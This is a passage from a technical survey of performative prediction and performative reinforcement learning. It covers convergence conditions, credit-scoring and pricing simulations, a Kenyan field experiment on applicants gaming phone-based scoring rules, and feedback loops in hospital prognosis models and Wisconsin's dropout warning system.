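A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π; π). Their smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability θ, A earns ½ − εθ and B earns ½ + εθ. With ε = 0.2, a policy that chooses A a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from A and 0.55 from B, for an average of 0.525. Retraining on those rewards would make the policy always choose B, but B's advantage depends on the policy sometimes choosing A. Always choosing B is stable but earns only 0.5.

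For repeated retraining to converge, Mandal and colleagues require rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy, with sensitivities ε_r and ε_p. They also add a penalty that favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions, and so supplies the curvature that strong convexity supplied before. With S states, the weight on this penalty must exceed

12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − ω)⁴

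With ten states, ω = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the penalty's weight must be about two million. If no reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a learner with that penalty would almost ignore its task. A weight this large guarantees that retraining settles, but a much smaller one may be enough. In a small simulated grid where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining settled with a weight of 1 when those agents' responses changed smoothly, and failed when they changed abruptly.

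The learner also sees only the situations that its current policy creates. A car that always waits for a large gap before turning collects no data on how drivers react when it edges forward. To handle finite samples, Mandal and colleagues therefore have to assume that the deployed policy already visits the states and actions that the best new policy would use. They prove their results only for environments with finitely many states and actions, and warn that a stable policy might not exist in more general ones.

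Later papers relax other parts of the framework. Rank and colleagues (2024) let the environment adjust gradually, and Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) study several agents that learn independently. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for finding only stable policies and looks for the optimal one.

Randomizing over policies helps less in reinforcement learning than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no other policy would get a higher average reward in the environments the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no small change of policy brings a first-order gain. Local stability weights each mistake by how often the deployed policies reach the state where it occurs. If a policy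 usually fails at the first stage of a task, its mistakes at later stages hardly count, even though a policy that got past the first stage would face those stages routinely.

Mandal proves that a learning algorithm can reach local stability however abruptly the environment reacts, even with several learners. For global stability, he constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short by at least a fixed amount. He then caps the total range over which policies can change the transitions at ε_P, without requiring small policy changes to have small effects. With this cap, the algorithm's shortfall is at most proportional to ωε_P/(1 − ω)³. When the learner observes only its own trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a multiple of ωε_P/(1 − ω). Ignoring constants, ω = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 give an upper bound of 9 and a lower bound of 0.09, where the largest possible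 total reward is 10.

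## What simulations show

The guarantees in the previous sections cover the worst case, so an operator whose system doesn't meet their conditions learns little from them. A simulation shows what retraining does on one problem, under an assumption about how people will react.

### Credit scoring with an assumed reaction

The best-known test, by Perdomo and colleagues, uses Give Me Some Credit, a dataset from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. The dataset describes the finances of 250,000 people, and the task is to predict who will default within two years. Perdomo and colleagues selected 18,357 records, 45% of them for people who defaulted, and rescaled each of the ten features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

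Applicants in the simulation can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. The other seven stay fixed. The bank scores applicants with a logistic regression model, fitted with a penalty on large weights. After each deployment, every applicant follows the best-response formula from the section on strategic classification, x′ = x − εθ, which changes the features but not whether the applicant defaults. The bank then refits its model to the changed data and deploys the new version.

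The simulation treats the 18,357 records as the whole population, so there is no sampling error. The code, part of a package of simulators called WhyNot, also returns all applicants to their original records before each new reaction. An optional setting lets applicants keep their earlier changes. With that setting and the same response formula, the data would never settle even if the bank kept one model forever, because each round would move every applicant by another εθ.

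Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Repeated gradient descent behaved the same way but took longer. Perdomo and colleagues also ran a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change. At a small ε, retraining reached a stable model close to the performatively optimal one, and at a large ε the models oscillated.

Some simulations used values of ε that are hard to imagine as human behaviour. In one run ε was 80, so every applicant would move a feature with a weight of 0.1 by eight standard deviations, whatever their starting point. Few people could change their number of credit lines by that much, and the number cannot fall below zero.

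### Convergence beyond the guarantee

Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition for repeated retraining, ε < γ/β. The penalty on large weights sets γ at 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the limit on ε is at most 0.027. For gradient descent, the 2020 paper's limit is less than 0.007. None of the tested values met it, but gradient descent still converged when ε was small.

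These results are consistent with the theorem, because its limit covers the worst case and the credit data are an easier problem. At ε = 1, the factor εβ/γ would be at least 37, so the theorem would allow the gap between two models to grow 37-fold in a round.

The real factor is smaller partly because γ includes only the curvature from the penalty. The logistic loss also has curvature, which depends on the data. If the features are uncorrelated and predictions are near 50%, the loss adds about 0.25 in every direction, more than four times as much as the penalty.

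The assumed reaction is also easy for a model to correct for, because every applicant moves by the same amount and the differences between them stay the same. If the model had an intercept, a constant added to every applicant's score, and the penalty did not apply to it, refitting could cancel the whole shift by changing only the intercept. Applicants react only to the weights, so they would make the same changes again, and retraining would settle after one refit at any value of ε. The loss in the paper has no such intercept, so the weights have to change instead. Whether retraining converges in this simulation therefore depends partly on a modeling choice unrelated to how people behave.

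A bank could not have checked the condition before retraining either, because Perdomo and colleagues calculated β from the models that retraining produced.

### Rejected applicants and a neural network

Mofakhami and colleagues used the same Kaggle data to test the resample-if-rejected reaction from the section on retraining. In their simulation, a bank rejects applicants with a probability that rises from δ to 1 as the network's prediction increases. Rejected applicants keep their fixed features and copy their changeable ones from another applicant chosen at random.

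Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that shifting every record by a formula can create applicants who could not exist, whereas this design borrows each value from a real person. The combinations can still be odd, for example when someone with a very low income acquires another applicant's three real estate loans. The convergence proof also assumes that the changeable features are independent of the fixed ones, which is unlikely for income and loans.

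A larger δ means weaker feedback. Suppose half of all cases get the lowest possible prediction and half the highest, and rejection replaces the whole record. With δ = 0.7, the bank rejects 70% of the first half and all of the second, and the mix changes from 50:50 to 57.5:42.5. With δ = 0.1, it rejects 10% of the first half and all of the second, and the mix becomes 72.5:27.5.

The network that settled at δ = 0.7 and 0.9 had a hidden layer of six units, and networks with 8, 16 and 32 units also settled. The theorem assumes an exact best fit, but the experiment ended each refit when the loss had almost stopped improving, so these runs are evidence that the result also holds under approximate training.

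Mofakhami and colleagues think the network settles by learning to rely less on the changeable features. The training data repeatedly pairs the same fixed features and outcome with different changeable features. But the network would learn much of this lower reliance without any feedback. At δ = 0.9, at least 90% of applicants get random values for the changeable features whatever the network predicts, so those features are of little use in predicting who will default.

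### A price that settles where nobody buys

A simulation can also converge to a bad result. *Performative Prediction made practical*, a post in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, plots the paths that different algorithms take. Its main example, adapted from Izzo and colleagues, is a retailer whose model sets a price. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the loss is revenue with a minus sign.

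Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a retailer's usual price is 6, that it can raise or lower the price by up to 5, and that average demand is 8 − 2θ, where θ is the change in price. A retailer that treats demand as fixed will choose the highest possible price whenever demand is above zero, so full retraining raises the price from 6 to 11. At 11 the formula gives an average demand of −2, which is impossible for a real shop, but it means that the lowest price, 1, now minimizes the loss. At a price of 1 demand is 18, so the price goes back to 11, and it alternates between the two from then on. This happens because the loss has no curvature in θ, as explained in the section on retraining.

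Taking one gradient step per round avoids the jumps. With a step size of 0.1, the price rises smoothly:

| Price | Average demand | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 6.80 | 6.40 | 43.5 |
| 7.44 | 5.12 | 38.1 |
| 10 (the limit) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (the optimum) | 10 | 50 |

The stable price is 10, where nobody buys anything. According to the data from that price, every other price would also earn nothing, so refitting gives no reason to change it. The stable price always brings demand to zero, because the post's formula sets the stable price change to the usual demand divided by ε.

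The post repeats the exercise with 100 products. One-step retraining again reached the stable prices, while gradient descent on performative risk, which takes customers' reaction into account, reached the optimal ones. One way to estimate the effect of that reaction uses the probability of the observed data under each model, and the other uses a function that gives exactly how each customer's demand changes. The first did noticeably worse with 100 products, perhaps because its estimates were too noisy.

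For problems outside the theorems, ICLR Blogposts suggest tracking both parts of the slope of performative risk, one from changing the model and the other from the resulting change in the data. The model's part is zero at the stable price of 10. At the optimal price of 5, the model's part is −10 and the data's part is +10, so they cancel.

They applied this check to a two-layer network trained on the Kaggle data, with applicants who respond strategically. Under one-step retraining, only the first part of the slope went to zero. Under gradient descent on performative risk, both parts went to zero, and they did so sooner with momentum or Adagrad, two common ways of adjusting the steps. They describe the first result as reaching a stable point, which goes too far because a network's loss can also have zero slope at a poor local minimum, where another network would fit the same data better. They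 acknowledge that the second result may not be the optimum, but argue that flat minima often perform well in practice. The evidence for that comes from ordinary training, where the data do not react to the model.

### Real records, invented reactions

These tests can all show whether an algorithm settles under a particular reaction, how many rounds it needs and whether it ends near the optimum. A failure is also informative, because an algorithm that cannot handle a simple, regular reaction is unlikely to do better with real people.

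Simulations can't establish that people react in the assumed way. The Kaggle records are real, but the people in them never saw any of these models. In the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, all applicants change their features, always in the direction that helps them. In the one by Mofakhami and colleagues, only rejected applicants change their features, and they do so at random. These assumptions can't both be right about the same applicants, and nothing in the default records supports either. A traffic simulator has the same limitation if its pedestrians follow rules that a programmer wrote.

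Simulations can also give an algorithm more information than an operator would have. The better of the two gradient methods in the pricing example required knowledge of how each customer reacts, a requirement Kehrenberg and colleagues call highly unrealistic for a deployed system. An operator would have to estimate those reactions from data.

Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, show how much an algorithm can learn when the kind of reaction is known. They simulated image and language tasks in which the mix of categories in each new round of data depends on how the previous model performed. A small module added to an existing network learned this dependence from a few rounds. It could then adjust the network's predictions before the next shift arrived, and accuracy fell much less than with standard ways of updating the network. But the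 module relies on a summary of whatever drives the shift, and Demirel and colleagues assume the developer knows what to include. A robotaxi developer would have to know in advance which features of the car's driving pedestrians respond to.

### Why researchers lack a recorded distribution map

The obvious remedy is to deploy a series of models, record the data that follow each one, and share the results with researchers. Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 survey that they knew of no work that had done this. Demirel and colleagues had also found that such data are rarely available and can be prohibitively expensive to collect.

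The first difficulty is that such a record would cover only the models that somebody had tried. If a bank wanted to test five weights for each of the three changeable features in the credit simulation, it would have to deploy 125 combinations, which would take more than ten years at one a month. A month per model is optimistic, because applicants may need years to rearrange their finances and apply again. Even with all 125 results, the stable and optimal models would probably lie between the tested ones. Filling the gaps would require an assumption about how people react, which the data were supposed to replace.

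The record would also cover only one type of model. If a bank had varied the weights of a logistic regression, researchers could not use the record to find how a neural network would have affected the same applicants, because the two models' parameters mean different things. Recording the prediction and decision for each applicant would help, provided that people respond to those rather than to another property of the model.

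Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting the data could be unethical, and ICLR Blogposts call it highly unethical to deploy several models on different populations solely to estimate their effects. The second judgment seems too strong for travel-time forecasts, where a worse model delays a driver by a few minutes, but it is much harder to dispute for loans or driving policies.

Both sources describe a narrower problem, called outcome performativity, as more promising. Here a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their recorded features. The school districts' graduation forecasts are an example, since extra help can't change a pupil's past grades. Researchers don't have to wait for people to change their features, and institutions that already act on predictions produce relevant data. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite two studies that used real data of this kind, although performative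 prediction was not the main subject of either and neither dataset is public.

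## Experiments and causal estimates of how people react

The credit simulations had to assume how applicants would react. An experiment can measure the reaction by giving randomly chosen people different rules and comparing what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) ran such an experiment in Kenya, which they believe is the first field test of a decision rule trained to anticipate manipulation.

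### A phone app in Nairobi

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide how much to lend based on records of phone use. At the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan, and some borrowers had learned to game the apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they paid people according to other predictions. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. Each week, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen "challenge". In control weeks, the payment did not depend on behaviour, so the app recorded people's ordinary habits. Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call (a shilling was worth about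 one US cent). In the final weeks, complex challenges paid participants up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones as a certain type of person would, such as a high earner.

The simple challenges measured how easily people could change each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues assume, as in the credit-score formula from the section on strategic classification, that the cost of a change grows with its square. If b is the reward per action and c is a cost parameter, then

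change in behaviour = b/c

Perdomo and colleagues gave every applicant the same cost. Here c can differ between behaviours and between people.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

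People could easily change how many texts they sent, but had much less control over who contacted them. Some of these estimates are rough. For example, a direct comparison of participants with different rewards gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. Overall, though, the challenges clearly changed behaviour, roughly in proportion to the reward, as the formula predicts. People responded less to penalties than to rewards.

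Differences in how much people react matter most for prediction. A rule with a constant term can cancel a shift that is the same for everyone (see the section on simulations). But if some people send 40 extra texts and others send none, the number of texts becomes a worse guide to income. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

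### A rule that anticipates gaming

The standard rule in the experiment was a LASSO regression, a linear model with a penalty that removes less useful features. It learned from the control weeks and took people's habits as fixed. The robust rule instead chooses its constant α and its weights β to minimize the average of

[y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]²

where y is the ideal payment, x is a person's ordinary behaviour and C⁻¹β is the estimated change in behaviour that the weights will cause. This is performative risk with an estimated reaction in place of the unknown distribution map, so the robust rule is an attempt at the performatively optimal model.

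For income, the ideal payment rose with a participant's income and reached 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. The standard rule added about 0.6 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.4 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, deducted only 0.1 cents for each text sent and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

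Björkegren and colleagues randomly chose which rule each participant faced and whether they could see it. Those who could see it got the formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap between actual and ideal payments (the root mean squared error) across all the complex challenges.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
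| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule shown, model's forecast | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Rule shown, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the standard rule on ordinary behaviour but 11% better once people could see the rule (p = 0.021). Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If the operator had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed the formula, error would have risen by only 9%.

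When the rule was hidden, people often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Participants who tried to look like high earners made about five fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant. Across all the complex challenges, 61% of the estimated changes went in the opposite direction from the one the rule rewarded when it was hidden, while about three-quarters went in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule.

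The advantage of the robust rule may be smaller in other settings. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the visible rules was not significant. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error existed before anyone gamed the rules. In the online appendix to a later version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose challenges partly by whether the two rules differed enough, a criterion missing from their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to favour outcomes more sensitive to manipulation.

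The model of behaviour predicted the robust rule's error well. It also predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rule's error, but the actual increase was about a fifth of the predicted one. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their approach ranks rules well but is less accurate about how badly an easily gamed rule will perform. An operator could use it to choose between two rules, but it would be less reliable for deciding whether a rule is safe.

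They also simulated repeated retraining with the estimated costs. Retraining performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds but then got worse, so an operator who stopped watching at that point would have misjudged it. In a challenge that rewarded people for resembling high scorers on an intelligence test, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

Asking people how others would react is cheaper than running an experiment. In a survey of 171 people, including researchers and online workers, the costs implied by the answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For income, a rule based on the survey still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the model predicted for the robust rule, but for the intelligence test it achieved none.

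### First reactions and settled behaviour

Each challenge in Kenya lasted less than a week, so the estimates cover only what people can change in that time. Björkegren and colleagues knew that people might later find easier ways to game a rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reports that they held focus groups to find the best methods and discussed ways of changing behaviour with every participant at enrolment. This gave participants some of the knowledge they would otherwise have gained slowly, but it couldn't speed up changes that take time, such as persuading friends to call more often. A week with a hidden rule also would not have revealed the fraudster with 30 SIM cards.

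If people react gradually, as in the earlier discussion of memory, and complete a fraction λ of their eventual change in the first week, the experiment measures λb/c instead of b/c and overestimates the cost c by a factor of 1/λ. If λ is 0.25, people who send 29 extra texts in the first week would eventually send 116 extra texts a week, and a rule based on the first week would rely too much on texts.

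The first reaction can also be larger than the lasting one. Under the standard income rule, sending 25 fewer texts earned about 10 cents, and many people might lose interest after a few weeks. Someone who needs a loan has more reason to persist. To measure the lasting reaction, researchers would have to keep one group on the same rule and a comparison group on another, and continue measuring until the difference between the groups stopped changing.

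Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt studied a much faster reaction, in online search. They wanted to estimate performative power, the most that a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Their browser extension rearranged people's search results and measured how clicks changed, which let them imitate a change of algorithm without the search company's help. Each rearrangement gives a lower limit on the company's power, because some other change might have a larger effect. For example, if moving a link from first place to second reduced its share of clicks from 40% to 25% (made-up numbers), the company could redirect at least 15% of the clicks on such searches.

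People click within seconds, but they trust the top result partly because earlier top results were useful. A search engine that put poor results first for months might lose some of that trust, and an experiment that rearranges results only briefly can't measure how much. Experiments in which people cross in front of an automated vehicle for the first time have the same limitation.

### Predicting from predictions

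Past records can sometimes replace a new experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies outcome performativity, in which predictions change people's outcomes but not their features. The reverse happened in the Kenyan experiment, where participants changed a feature, their phone use, while the target, such as their income, stayed the same.

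The quantity they want to estimate is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

M is the average outcome for people with features x if the operator gave them the prediction ŷ, regardless of what its model would have predicted. The "do" in the formula marks this intervention. An operator that knew M could evaluate a new model before deploying it by putting the new model's predictions into the formula.

Records of features and outcomes alone are not enough. Suppose that each extra percentage point of predicted default risk adds α points to the actual risk, because the bank charges a higher interest rate. A model fitted to old records learns how often people defaulted under the old predictions. If the bank then deploys a different model, the fitted model's mean squared error rises by

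α² E[(f_old(x) − f_new(x))²]

If α = 0.3 and the predictions differ by 20 points for everyone, the fitted model's risk estimates are off by 6 points on average, and more records from the old system would not reduce this error.

The natural remedy is to record each prediction and treat it as another input, so that a second model predicts Y from both X and Ŷ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this predicting from predictions. In general it does not work if the old predictions were a fixed function of the features, because the two inputs then always change together. In a small example, the old model predicts ŷ = 2x and the recorded outcomes are y = 3x. At least three explanations fit the records perfectly, and they disagree about what would happen under a new model that predicts ŷ = x:

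| Possible explanation | Outcome under the old model | Outcome under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3x | 3x | 3x |
| y = x + ŷ | 3x | 2x |
| y = −x + 2ŷ | 3x | x |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which records can distinguish between such explanations. The simplest is when the predictions include randomness, which some operators add to protect privacy or for fairness. Suppose two people both have x = 1, but one receives a prediction of 2 and the other receives 3. Under the first explanation in the table, both outcomes are 3. Under the second, they are 3 and 4, and under the third, they are 3 and 5.

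Without randomness, an operator can separate the effect of predictions from the direct effect of features if the two differ in complexity. If predictions follow a complicated curve, and the features' direct effect on outcomes is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This works when the deployed model is overparameterized, meaning that it is more flexible than the relationship it has to learn. But the operator can't confirm from the records that the direct effect is a straight line. If it also curves, the operator will attribute some of the features' own effect to the predictions.

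Discrete predictions can also help estimate how people react. A bank that sorts applicants into interest-rate bands charges different rates to people just above and just below a boundary, although they are otherwise almost identical. If the direct effect of applicants' features on defaults is smooth, a jump in defaults at the boundary is the effect of the band. The jump is direct evidence only about people near the boundary, so applying it to everyone else requires a further assumption.

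In their tests, when these conditions held, standard supervised learning found relationships that still worked for newly deployed models. All of this requires a record of the predictions. An operator that kept its old model and the exact inputs could recalculate predictions that followed a fixed formula, but it could not recover random noise it had not stored. If a clerk sometimes overrode the model, the records would also need to include the clerk's decisions.

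The method assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. It therefore doesn't apply to most traffic forecasts, because a driver's delay depends mainly on the forecasts other drivers receive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future work.

When people react slowly, the records include only the part of their reaction that happens before the operator measures the outcome. If a bank records defaults two years after each loan, its data include two years of the borrower's response to the interest rate. But those borrowers dealt with the old system, and people might respond differently to the same prediction once they have learned how a new system behaves.

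### Testing for feedback in a data stream

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see the difficulty of identifying the causal effect as an important practical obstacle, and suggest developing tests for performativity that require less. In the checkerboard test from the first section, Gower-Winter and colleagues give arbitrary labels to different parts of a feature's range and regularly swap them. This test checks only whether predictions are changing the data.

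For each period between swaps, the test compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how much more common each class has become. It does this separately for cases that received the correct label and cases that received the wrong one. With the default settings, a stream of 100,000 cases contains 100 such periods. A Mann–Whitney U test then ranks all the changes together and checks whether those in one group rank higher than chance would explain. If they do, the test reports feedback.

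Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected performative drift, so they built a simulator. Each kind of case starts with a random weight between 0 and 1, which determines how often that kind appears. In the main experiments, every correct label adds a fixed amount to the weight. With 2,500 cases between swaps, the detection rate began to fall when this amount was below 0.001. The test also detected feedback they had added to three existing datasets.

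Dividing the feature's range into narrow bands made detection harder when people's features changed from one case to the next. Someone who receives one label may return with slightly different features, land in a neighbouring band and receive the opposite label, which weakens the feedback the test is meant to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore recommend wide bands.

An operator would probably want to use its real model for most cases and assign arbitrary labels only to the rest. In the simulations, the detection rate fell as the real model's share grew, so a safer experiment is less likely to detect feedback. False alarms usually came from only one of the two classes. An operator could reduce them by requiring alarms in both classes, but would then miss feedback that affects only one.

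The test gives only a yes or no, not an estimate of M or the distribution map. It also detects only reactions that appear before the next swap. If spammers take a week to change their emails and the labels swap every day, their reaction to one label may arrive while the filter is giving the opposite one. The test could then miss the filter's effect on the emails it receives.

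## Feedback observed in hospitals, schools, policing and language models

Few operators can assign predictions at random, so most evidence of feedback in deployed systems comes from ordinary records. These records are hard to interpret because they can make a harmful model look accurate or a useful one look wrong.

In hospitals and schools, the feedback is mostly outcome performativity: predictions change outcomes but not features. Kim and Perdomo introduced the term, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality*. The distribution map then has a simple form:

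x comes from a fixed distribution, and y = 1 with probability M(x, f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction, and M, from the previous section, gives the average outcome for people with features x who receive that prediction. A new model changes only the second step. The form is no longer exact if people also change their features, as when a patient who wants follow-up care exaggerates her symptoms before leaving hospital.

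### When treatment prevents the predicted event

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model forecasts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously low within six hours. Clinicians respond to a high predicted risk with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, many of these patients never develop dangerously low blood pressure, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk.

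*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) concludes that the more effective a model and its treatments are, the faster the model appears to degrade. It warns that refitting may not be the best response, and an example with made-up numbers shows why.

Suppose that 200 patients have a warning sign, and that 40% of them would have a dangerous drop in blood pressure without early treatment. Staff treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 20%. A model trained on old records forecasts 40%, so staff treat all 200, which reduces the number of patients who have a drop from 80 to 20. The new records show a rate of 10%, and a model retrained on them forecasts 10%. Staff then treat none of the next 200 such patients, and 80 have a drop. The next retraining brings the forecast back to 40%, and the cycle repeats, as it did for the road that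 fills whenever an app predicts light traffic.

If staff respond gradually to the forecast, the cycle stops but the harm continues. Suppose the share of patients they treat rises steadily with the forecast, from nobody at 0% to everyone at 40%. A forecast of p then leads to a rate of 0.4 − 0.75p. The sensitivity is 0.75, which is below the limit of 1 for squared error, so retraining converges. The first four forecasts are 40%, 10%, 32.5% and 15.6%, and later ones approach 22.9%.

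| Forecast | Actual rate | Falls among 200 patients | Performative risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (original model) | 10% | 20 | 0.180 |
| 31% (performatively optimal) | 16.8% | 34 | 0.160 |
| 22.9% (performatively stable) | 22.9% | 46 | 0.176 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right, but more than twice as many patients fall under it as under the original model. The performatively optimal model is also worse for patients than the original. Minimizing performative risk would protect more people only if the loss counted falls, as it counted defaults in the earlier lending example.

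A hospital could instead train the model to forecast what would happen without treatment, or under each possible treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". It requires records of similar patients who received different treatments, and a hospital that treats everyone with the warning sign stops producing such records. Hospitals can also record how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they usually follow it and the model appears less accurate over time, the treatment may be working.

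### When an accurate model does harm

Feedback goes the other way if clinicians withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses radiotherapy for patients near the end of life as its main example. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital gives it only to patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so they don't get the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation.

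As a made-up example, suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. The model learns these rates, and the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, whose six-month survival falls to 20 in 100. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours.

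AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment because the model has widened the gap between the two groups. An operator who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more patients had died.

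The AUC can still be informative to someone who knows how the hospital treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that uses a model to treat only patients with good forecasts. They show that a rise in AUC means harm if the hospital previously treated everyone and benefit if it previously treated nobody. Their result applies only to a single yes-or-no feature and those two earlier policies. In their calculations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

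They also consider calibration, which means that among patients with a forecast of 40%, about 40% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated on records from both before and after its deployment, it can't have changed anyone's chances. Either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail a calibration check, because it forecast 40% survival and only 20% survived. But if the hospital responds by retraining, the new forecast is 20% and the same patients go untreated. The model then passes the check and is performatively stable, though it is still harmful.

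Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only when the forecast is above 10%. The patients die without it, and recalibration lowers the forecast to 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would never learn this from its records.

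These papers show how feedback can mislead a hospital, but neither measures it in patients, and real cases are ambiguous. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that a widely used commercial sepsis model was poor at identifying patients who would develop sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such results could mean that a model generalizes badly, or that clinicians acted on its warnings and helped patients. They recommend distinguishing these explanations by randomly choosing which groups of clinicians have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

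### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin is one of the few places where researchers have directly tested whether a deployed model's predictions changed anything. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, race and family income. High-school counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new pupils to look at first.

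The department sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk, and recommended that schools start with the 11% at high risk. But it did not prescribe how schools should help these pupils or systematically record what help they received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

A high-risk label is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines separately whether the system ranked pupils correctly and whether its labels helped them. The data cover about 215,000 pupils who received predictions in eighth grade.

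The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. But the scores greatly understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

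If warnings led to effective help, as in the sepsis example, the scores would be too pessimistic. Judging by the labels' effect on pupils near the cut-off, the Wisconsin gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression discontinuity, which is like comparing borrowers just above and below the boundary of an interest-rate band. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 0.785. Pupils just above this cutoff were labelled moderate-risk but were otherwise almost identical to those just below it.

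| Change of label | Pupils compared | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The estimates have the intended sign, but both are compatible with no effect. The second also halves, to 2.4 points, when pupils up to twice as far from the cutoff are included. Perdomo and colleagues left out districts that never logged on to see the scores, so failure to log on doesn't explain the weak result. One possible reason is that schools lacked the guidance or money to turn a warning into useful help.

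The labels might also have discouraged some pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) quotes a former Milwaukee pupil who objected that the system was "already labeling" children instead of giving them a chance. The comparison at the line measures the net effect, so it can't separate any discouragement from the benefits of extra help.

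A second test looked for effects away from the cutoff by checking whether pupils' warnings helped predict their outcomes. A model given pupils' warnings as well as their features had an AUC of 0.863, not meaningfully different from the 0.862 of a model given only the features. But similar pupils received different predictions only because the department retrained the model every year, and Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have produced enough variation to detect an effect.

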